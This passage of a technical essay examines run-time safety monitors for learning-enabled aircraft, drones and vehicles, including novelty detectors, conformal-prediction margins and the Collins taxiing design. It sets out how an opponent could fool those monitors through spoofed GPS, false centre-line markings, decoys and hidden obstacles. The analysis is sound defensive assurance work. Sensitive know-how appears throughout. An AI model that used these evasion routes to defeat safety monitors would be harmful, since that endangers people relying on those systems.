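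Which monitor engineers should choose depends on whether they want to catch the network's errors or detect unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors using two types of network and 27 sets of novel, degraded or attacked images. The monitor that flags features outside the ranges in its reference data caught the largest share of the network's errors, but it was not the best at detecting unfamiliar images. A simple version of this monitor caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, when training images that the network got wrong were removed from the reference data, with almost no loss of precision.

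Predicting errors instead of measuring familiarity leaves an attacker's task much the same, though. Guérin and colleagues stress that these two goals are ways of evaluating monitors, and that the monitors themselves work alike. The attacker can compute a change to the input to manipulate either kind of score.

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) monitor the whole system instead of the network. In their motivating example, a simulated cart balances a pole. They varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, which took the controller into states unlike those in training. In many of these settings, the states became far less probable under the training data while the pole stayed safely upright, so a novelty detector would have stopped the system unnecessarily.

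The monitor predicts the next few positions and computes a safety margin. Suppose a small car must stay at least 0.3 metres from every wall, and its predicted distances from the nearest wall over five steps are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.5 metres. The smallest is 0.45, so the margin is 0.15 metres. The monitor then subtracts an allowance for prediction error and raises an alarm if the result is negative. An allowance of 0.2 metres would trigger the alarm, but 0.1 would not.

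The allowance adapts using a method called adaptive conformal prediction. The monitor keeps a working error rate $\delta_t$ and updates it after each step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

Here δ is the target error rate, γ controls the speed of adjustment, and $e_t$ is 1 if the last allowance was too small and 0 otherwise. An error lowers the working rate, which makes the next allowance larger. This limits the average error rate for any sequence of inputs, familiar or not. With Lin and colleagues' settings (a δ of 10% and a γ of 0.005), the allowance can be too small in at most 20.5% of 200 steps, or 10.2% of 10,000. But the limit applies only to the average over time, so the errors could all happen just before a collision.

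The guarantee also depends on accurate measurements. Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has error-free information about the map, the system's state and the obstacles. In their tests, missing or noisy lidar readings affected the car's controller but not the monitor. An opponent who hides an obstacle from the monitor's own sensors corrupts both the predicted margin and the later "true" margin that the monitor learns from, so the monitor would report success while the car drove into the obstacle.

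Like the F-16's collision monitor, a monitor that enforces limits on position, altitude or speed depends only on the vehicle's own state, which an opponent can't change with paint. But a monitor for a rule such as "do not fire on a civilian vehicle" still depends on some sensor the opponent can influence.

### The Collins Aerospace taxiing design

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a Collins Aerospace design that combines several of these ideas. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway or runway, and this estimate guides the steering. Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means, and a fourth checks whether the camera image resembles the training data.

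A selector picks the conventional monitor with the most trustworthy estimate. A contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The engineers generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that the software meets those specifications.

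They tested the design by deliberately using badly trained networks. In one demonstration, a network trained only on morning images had to taxi an aircraft at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This is good evidence that the monitors protect against poor training, but nobody in the demonstration was trying to mislead them. The last column of the table considers deliberate attempts to mislead the monitors, which the presentation does not cover.

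| Monitor | Source of its estimate | How an opponent might reach it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Velocity from satellite signals | False or jammed radio signals |
| Computer vision | Edges and patterns of the centre line | False markings, or altered camera data |
| Inertial | Acceleration measured on board | Indirectly, through its starting position |
| Confidence | Familiarity of the camera image | An image that scores as familiar |

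The monitors are diverse but not fully independent. The vision monitor can reset the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from whichever of those two estimates is better. One false centre line could therefore mislead both the network and the vision monitor, and the error could then spread to the other two monitors. The inertial monitor is the hardest for an outside attacker to manipulate, but it drifts. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after ten seconds and two metres after 20.

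The conventional estimates provide the main protection, and the system uses the novelty detector only to decide when to recover from a temporary slow or halt command. An attacker who fools the detector could still help to release the aircraft too early. The proofs establish that the selector and contingency manager follow their rules for the estimates they receive, but not that those estimates are true. An attacker who only wants to block a runway could try to make the monitors disagree or lose confidence until the aircraft halts.

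Cofer also questions whether engineers can always find monitors and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because engineers can measure an aircraft's position, unlike a truck's type, in several conventional ways.

### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) already expects more than a novelty detector. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes EASA guidance as distinguishing between monitoring a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. To monitor the internal representation, the paper proposes checking that the internal features the model relies on are present, and discarding the prediction if they aren't. A good decoy would probably pass this check, since it is designed to produce those features.

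EASA also expects designers to define the conditions in which a learned component should work. Dario and colleagues quote these as including "environmental, geographical, and/or time-of-day restrictions". A monitor can enforce many of these limits by checking the time, location and weather. These limits exclude untested conditions, but an opponent can satisfy all of them by, for example, placing a decoy on a clear morning.

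An older standard for uncrewed aircraft, ASTM F3269-17, covers the use of monitors to limit the behavior of complex software. Cofer describes the aim as a standard strong enough for the US aviation regulator to let manufacturers change the learned component without recertifying the aircraft. Much of the safety argument would then depend on the claim made about the monitor.

### Stating a claim against an opponent

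An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that engineers can measure the false-alarm rate of an advanced detector of out-of-scope inputs but can't justify an absolute detection rate, because they have no representative sample of out-of-scope inputs.

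Simpler checks can support a numerical estimate of the share of out-of-scope uses they catch. In the paper's example, half of a component's out-of-scope uses occur outside Germany, and a location check catches 99% of those, so it catches at least 49.5% of the total. Even this calculation fails against an opponent who knows about the check, because they will attack inside Germany, and the share of out-of-scope uses outside the country may fall to zero.

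Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose reporting the hazard a monitor removes, the hazard that remains and the useful work the monitor prevents. If we count every wrong label as equally hazardous, the simple runway detector described earlier removed about a fifth of the hazard on ordinary images and blocked far more correct outputs than wrong ones. These averages weight each input by how often it occurs, so a claim about how a monitor performs against an opponent needs separate figures for each kind of attack. Ferreira and colleagues likewise say that a monitor's tests should include every threat the safety analysis identifies. They expect adversarial inputs to fool generic monitors.

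For the drone, a useful claim might read as follows, with invented figures:

The threshold flags 5% of ordinary frames. The test team had a copy of the detector and could repaint a truck, but could not alter the drone's data. It used patterns computed against the detector's score and patterns copied from familiar vehicles. In two weeks, it got 12 of 200 paint schemes past the detector. The first success took three days and cost $4,000. The team did not test netting, heated decoys, replayed video or attempts to force the fallback.

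The 12 successes are a 6% success rate, but an opponent needs only one, so the three days and $4,000 are more informative. These figures are only upper limits, since a better team might be quicker. The claim also stops being valid when engineers retrain the network, change the threshold or add a sensor.

A physical limit can support a firmer claim than a failed attack can. In Reifschneider's study, a boat labelled as recreational that starts six nautical miles out and never exceeds the closing-speed limit needs at least 31 minutes to arrive, whatever route it takes. This minimum time follows from distance and speed, so a stronger search for attacks cannot overturn it. It holds only if the radar track is accurate and the limit is right for the boat's label. A boat that breaks the limit near the end may also set off the alarm too late for anyone to respond.
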